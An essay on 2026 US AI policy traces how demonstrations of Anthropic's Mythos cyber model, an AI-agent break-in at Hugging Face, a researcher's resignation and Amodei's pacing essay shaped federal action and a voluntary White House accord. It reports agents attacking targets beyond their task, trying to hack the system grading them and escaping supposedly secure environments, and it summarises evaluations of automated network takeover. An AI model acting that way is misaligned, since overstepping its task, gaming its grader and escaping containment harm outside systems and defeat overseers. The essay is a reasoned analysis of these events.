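| Power to block a release | Yes, for those four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism | None in the framework; export controls used in June |
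| Safety incidents | Prompt reporting | No process for public reporting |

Days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The public also lost a source of corroboration just as the government began to rely on its own judgement of which models were dangerous.

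### Which actions came from the model

The meeting with the banks, the request to hold back access and the restriction in June all concerned Mythos by name. The link to the executive order is less direct but still strong. CIO Dive connected the order with fears about Mythos at the time, and the wording supports this. Trump told agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", which is nearly the same list Vance gave on the call. Officials also had a working example in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and they copied it closely in the plan to give trusted partners early access so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

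I can't find a federal action in these months that depends on either essay. The June essay came too late to influence the order. The licensed assessors in July's FRONTIER Act resemble one of Amodei's options for testing, but he presented that option as an existing idea called "regulatory markets", so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence. The January essay may have made some officials more willing to believe the briefings, but this kind of conceptual uptake leaves few records.

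Vance is a rare example of one person who encountered both methods. Reading "AI 2027" in 2025 did not visibly change his position on the race with China. A year later, a briefing on a real model prompted him to telephone the heads of the industry. But he is only one man, and the two requests differed. Kokotajlo's interviewer had asked him about pausing AI, while the Mythos briefing called for repairing software, which is compatible with beating China.

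The wider comparison has the same problem. Amodei addressed his essays to everyone and asked mainly for laws, which only legislators can pass. Anthropic briefed officials in person on a danger that several agencies already had a duty to deal with, and they could act at once by calling a meeting. They also faced a deadline, because others would soon have the same capability. Any of these differences could have made officials respond faster, even to a well-argued memorandum. Argument had also worked before without a demonstration, when California and New York passed the transparency laws that Anthropic supported, though those laws cost their governments little.

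Still, the administration acted on a warning from a company it was trying to cut off. Even Sacks, who thought people were wrong to treat Mythos like "some existential threat", believed they needed to use such tools to strengthen their defences.

A demonstration mainly persuades people of the danger it demonstrates. The government's test covers hacking, which Amodei gave a paragraph in January, but apparently not biological weapons or loss of control, which he took more seriously. I wouldn't call this distortion, since nobody altered his evidence. A company can show officials a flaw in a browser and then have it repaired, but there is no comparably safe way to show that an AI can help someone start a pandemic. Amodei therefore still has to rely on argument to warn officials about the worst dangers in his essays.

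The government would probably have acted without Mythos, but later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed closely, and OpenAI consulted the administration before previewing a version specialised in cybersecurity.

### How far the evidence supported the alarm

Most outsiders couldn't test Mythos Preview, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one sceptic who said it "smells overhyped". Wiblin had made an alarmed video about the model, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50 percent.

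Britain's AI Security Institute did get access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

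The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The researchers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, but they couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding fits Vance's worry about small-town banks and hospitals better than fears for the Pentagon.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and treated writing exploits separately from finding flaws. For exploits, the researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models nearly level, partly because they used a weaker early version of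 Mythos.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A fair test would run old and new models on the same code with the same budget, but nobody had published one. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

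So the alarm was justified for exploits and somewhat overstated for discovery. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that wide access would force companies to repair flaws much faster. Critics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 came out without a catastrophe. That is weak evidence against the worst fears, because OpenAI also restricted its most capable hacking model and defenders were repairing flaws.

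### Whose interest the warnings served

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how powerful the product is. Anthropic gave some of the world's richest companies free credits to try Mythos Preview and announced the price they would pay once the credits ran out. Few people outside that group could check Anthropic's claims. Quartz had already described the January essay as "a positioning statement" from a billionaire who was leading the gold rush he warned about.

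The more serious charge is that Anthropic could benefit from the rules it supports. Much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. If testing costs $10 million, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million. Compulsory testing could protect Anthropic from smaller challengers, and chip controls could hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei asked for both in June, the month Anthropic filed for a share listing. Some of the praise for tougher oversight wasn't independent of Anthropic. Brad Carson, who welcomed the government's change of direction, co-leads a political group that Anthropic has funded, and Amodei thanks him for comments on the June essay.

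Anthropic's defenders can reply that the rules it requests would also bind Anthropic. It kept its best model off the market for two months, and says that for some models the filters against biological weapons account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. The transparency laws it supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also lists AI companies among the groups that might seize power, and wants outsiders to watch these companies.

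This answers the charge only in part, because a rule that burdens Anthropic can still help it by burdening rivals more. The exemption for small companies is better evidence against the charge than Anthropic's sacrifice, since a self-serving rule would target those companies. But the June proposal sets its threshold by computing power, so it could cover a small company that trains a large model. The August framework is hard to read as a victory for Anthropic, because it covers Anthropic's own models and leaves out open ones. It did give large companies another advantage, because they saw the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about being left uninformed.

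The restriction of 12 June was close to a natural test of whether Anthropic wanted rules only for its rivals. If it did, it should have lost its enthusiasm for rules once the government blocked its own model. Anthropic did object to the standard, arguing that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. But it also announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it would do more testing with the government before releases, and in September Amodei published another essay asking for more restraint. These actions are consistent with sincere concern, but also with needing the government's permission to sell its product.

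Showing that Mythos was dangerous can't settle Anthropic's motives, because a true warning can also be good for business. It would help to know what Anthropic does when safety conflicts with its business interests, for instance whether it would accept testing costs that rise with a company's revenue. Its private lobbying would reveal more. According to Axios, companies sent back marked-up drafts of the August framework, and the final version contained no process for publicly reporting incidents. Anthropic's marked-up draft would show whether the company had asked for the reporting that Amodei called for in June.

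## The resignation, the essay and the White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic chose to demonstrate Mythos to officials, but OpenAI's demonstration in July 2026 was an accident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Between July and mid-September, more than 1,300 AI company employees, a researcher who had just resigned and Anthropic's chief executive called for ways to slow AI development. President Trump dismissed such calls, then on 29 September signed an accord with six companies that provides for audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

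### The break-in and the July letter

The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behaviour was alarming. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Members of Congress demanded urgent action.

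That same month, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter to the US government. According to the think tank IFP, the signatories claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should therefore build the option to "pace" it. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request for "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that pacing would need.

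### Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". His argument went roughly like this:

1. AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform whole fields overnight and acquire real power.
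2. The people building them believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many senior people play this down in the press but admit their fear in private.
3. Many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.
4. No private company should take this gamble. Anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extremely confident that there is no better course.
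5. Coordination is possible. The Hugging Face attack has made agreements between American companies on the pace of development more realistic. Preventing a global race may take costlier steps, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

He ended by urging other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of carrying on because it was happening anyway.

Much of this is testimony about what Coxon's colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed it about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post, judging by the time-based ID numbers X gives to posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve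 alignment for superintelligence". Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", according to paddo, and Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Hubinger's version was milder than Coxon's in its timeframe. Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade, about four years away at most, while Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10 percent covered the next ten years.

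News reports made both men's statements stronger. Hubinger had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan, but Stanciuc wrote that the company "is not on a path to finding one". Forlini's headline attributed to Coxon the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030, although Coxon had said that the people building AI believed this. He evidently shared their fear, so the distortion is small, but it turned an insider's testimony into a forecast that critics could easily attack.

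### Why this resignation spread

By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which got about 6 million, according to paddo. A view on X means little more than that a post appeared on somebody's screen, but the gap is still very large. Seniority can't explain it, because Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, while few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

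Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, mainly emphasizes worry that had already built up. People had been giving such warnings for years, but most of the warnings had not spread beyond the community they came from. By September, the public had heard about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. More people outside the industry had begun to think that AI might concern them.

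Coxon also had help from the press. He had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert suspects, but does not claim to know, that Coxon had also told AI safety groups about his plans and asked them to spread the posts. This can explain how the thread got its first readers. It explains much less convincingly how widely the thread spread, because such press arrangements are common and Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the result.

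Insiders' worry alone had not been enough to cause the surge in public attention either. The July letter had over 1,300 signatories, all with inside knowledge, but *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the surge to the days after Coxon's posts. A resignation is easier to tell as a story than a letter about technical and governance tools. Resigning also cost Coxon money. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

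Corroboration probably did more to keep the story going than to start it. Richard Clarke had observed that decision-makers ask an alarmed expert, "Who else believes you?" Within hours, a journalist could name Hubinger, who was responsible for alignment at the same company. The most quotable number, 10 percent, also came from Hubinger, as Coxon had not given a probability. The chief executives then made their own statements, which Hiscott and Hendrycks say added to the surge.

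Public worry seems to have made a large reaction possible, and corroboration made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. The two factors are hard to separate, because Hubinger might not have written so bluntly if the public had not been paying attention.

### Objections to Coxon's warning

Critics pointed out that Coxon had not been at Anthropic for long. His three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, and his short stay is a reason to be careful with his account of what Anthropic's leaders say in private. But people who had been there longer confirmed his main point, and his time at OpenAI let him compare the two companies. Lambert describes worse attacks, in which factions in the AI world tried to discredit Coxon through his account's metadata and personal details.

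Others thought that political groups had orchestrated it. Lambert's phrase, "opportunistic media coordination", seems fair. Senator Bernie Sanders was among the politicians who joined in, but by X's post numbering he posted about 15 hours after Coxon, so he could easily have been reacting to the news. Coordination also has little bearing on whether a warning is true. Szilard, for example, spent weeks arranging a courier and a famous signature for the 1939 letter.

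A better objection is that people treated personal estimates as research findings. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and did not derive the figure from any published calculation. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and suspects that people at the companies, especially Anthropic, live among colleagues who make extreme forecasts seem normal. If so, the agreement between Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe but much weaker evidence about the danger, because the three had been reading the same documents and talking to each other.

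Lambert's main technical disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He accepts that models are superhuman at mathematics and in parts of software engineering. But people still have to decide how to divide up computing power and organise the work, and he expects those bottlenecks to hold back the acceleration. He also thinks that AI-caused disasters short of extinction, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, deserve serious debate. Audits and security rules would therefore make sense even to somebody who shared his view of extinction, though a ban on improving models would be harder to justify.

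### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his third long essay of the year. In January he had wanted governments to wait for stronger evidence before imposing tougher rules, and in June he had asked for a regulator. Now he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

He gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

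Coxon's resignation is not among these reasons. The wording isn't evidence of Coxon's influence either, since the employees who signed the July letter had already written of a need to "pace the frontier". The thread may have affected when Amodei published, and it certainly meant that more people were paying attention, but it probably did less to change his mind.

Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

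His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.
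2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Chief executives of rival companies quickly agreed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, responded favourably. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their agreement required little of them at this stage, because nobody had to slow down until the others did. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for good reasons.

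Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse. But he did not trust the industry to restrain itself, and complained that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. His most specific criticism, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), is of Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the state can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, can only report what it finds.

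This is a sound objection to Anthropic's own commitment. It is less fair to the whole plan, since Amodei wanted governments to make the arrangement compulsory. Unless they do, an evaluator's main way to apply pressure is publicity, which may matter to a company about to sell shares.

A slowdown might also help China, a worry Vance had raised in 2025. Amodei shares it and promises that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. He hopes to gain a year or two, but the best openly available models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the leaders. If American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese ones did not, the lead would be gone well before the year was over. The second step could therefore gain a few months at most. A longer delay would depend on China agreeing to slow down too, or on export controls that keep Chinese companies short of chips.

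Amodei asked for both controls to protect the American lead and talks with China in his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The two requests conflict somewhat, because the controls also give China a grievance to raise in the talks. Coxon doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race and thought preventing one might justify a temporary ban, but Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

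### From Trump's dismissals to the accord

Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and again on 14 September. Fifteen days later he met Amodei and other AI executives at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the signatories had agreed on how to handle AI far smarter than people. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives another title for the document, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

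OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should have internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should make sure the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator should check them from outside. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

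| | Coxon, 8 September | Amodei, 12 September | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Agreements between US companies; perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | Limits on unchecked progress, with government support | No limit |
| Outside checks | No specific request | Evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | An external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls |
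| Checks by the company | Rigorous understanding of a model's mind before superintelligent training runs | Common safety standards; more work on alignment | Internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee; regular meetings between companies to establish standards |
| Other countries | Prevent a global race | Coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible | Nothing |
| Who decides | Not a private company alone | Governments should require embedded evaluators | Companies, voluntarily; laws may make sense later |

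The accord satisfied part of Amodei's first step. In November he wrote that it had "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluation. That description is generous, because an auditor can assess a company's controls on a short visit, using documents the company selects. Amodei wanted evaluators to have enough access to see for themselves what was going on. The accord also partly addressed his second step, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, but they accepted no limit on the rate of progress. The White House had acted separately on his third step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

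The request to limit the speed of development reached Trump intact and he rejected it, so his refusal was not distortion in the sense used here. He called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so his position had changed less than the ceremony might suggest. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were settled. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord was in many ways a positive step but left other questions unanswered.

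Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and the wording supports him. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", which describes what happened at Hugging Face and the incidents that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The rest of the structure (internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee) closely resembles the way large companies already check their accounts. A government lawyer could have drafted these terms without reading Amodei or Coxon, so they don't establish that the warnings led to the accord.

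Some evidence points the other way. The framework the White House completed in August apparently covered only hacking in any detail, whereas the accord also covers alignment, biosecurity and chemical threats. The break-in can explain the interest in alignment, because it showed agents pursuing aims that nobody had given them. Nobody had demonstrated an AI-assisted biological attack, so biosecurity must have been included partly because of arguments about the risk. But many people besides Amodei had been making those arguments for years.

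Most likely, the incidents gave Trump something to respond to, and the public alarm after Coxon's resignation made it awkward to do nothing. The agreement among the chief executives then made a voluntary deal easy to arrange. If this is right, the thread and the essay helped bring about a policy that fell well short of what either Coxon or Amodei had asked for.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team is little use if executives can ignore it. The accord partly addresses this problem by having the team report to independent board members, but they may have less technical knowledge than the executives and the same interest in the company's success.

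### The Senate bill and Anthropic's draft

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on an AI safety bill that September. They had begun drafting it before Coxon posted anything, although some reports presented it as a result of his resignation. At most, his thread increased the pressure on them to finish, and any effect was brief, since Everett and Gold reported before the end of the month that the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled. The accord may have made it easier to leave the talks stalled, because senators who disliked regulation could now point to the companies' promises. The accord left open the possibility that laws might eventually make sense, but it committed nobody to passing one.

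Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

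This was a much weaker power than Amodei had proposed for his regulator in June. A court case takes time, and the government may not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. Anthropic may have softened the text because it thought a stronger one could not pass, as companies and legislators often do. A weak law could still be better than a voluntary accord. But when a company asks for strict rules in its essays and circulates milder ones in private, readers can reasonably trust the private version more.

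The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Amodei had written that such preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters like child safety. Anthropic admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the wording.

By November, Amodei was presenting only an early outline of possible legislation, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed, so that AI could not fully take over the work of improving itself, and pace frontier development in general. The last two principles go beyond what he had asked Congress for in June. Anthropic said it had already taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily, such as working with embedded evaluators.

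### The deadlines announced in December

Trump had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge. The commission enforces competition law, so its chairman could have helped with the legal obstacle to an agreement on pace. The task force has not announced anything about pace since then.

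It met the six companies on 3 December and put dates on the accord for the first time. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

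The word "aim" comes from the White House's statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are also internal, so a company with lax standards could pass an audit that a stricter company would fail. The task force could fix this by publishing a common minimum, and the companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards. Hiring an auditor may change very little at Anthropic, which was already working with outside evaluators. The deadline should matter more at companies that had not given outside evaluators access.

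The task force must write its own report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the period began when Trump announced the task force on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the deadline for the standards. The task force will probably have to finish it before any of the new auditors has reported.
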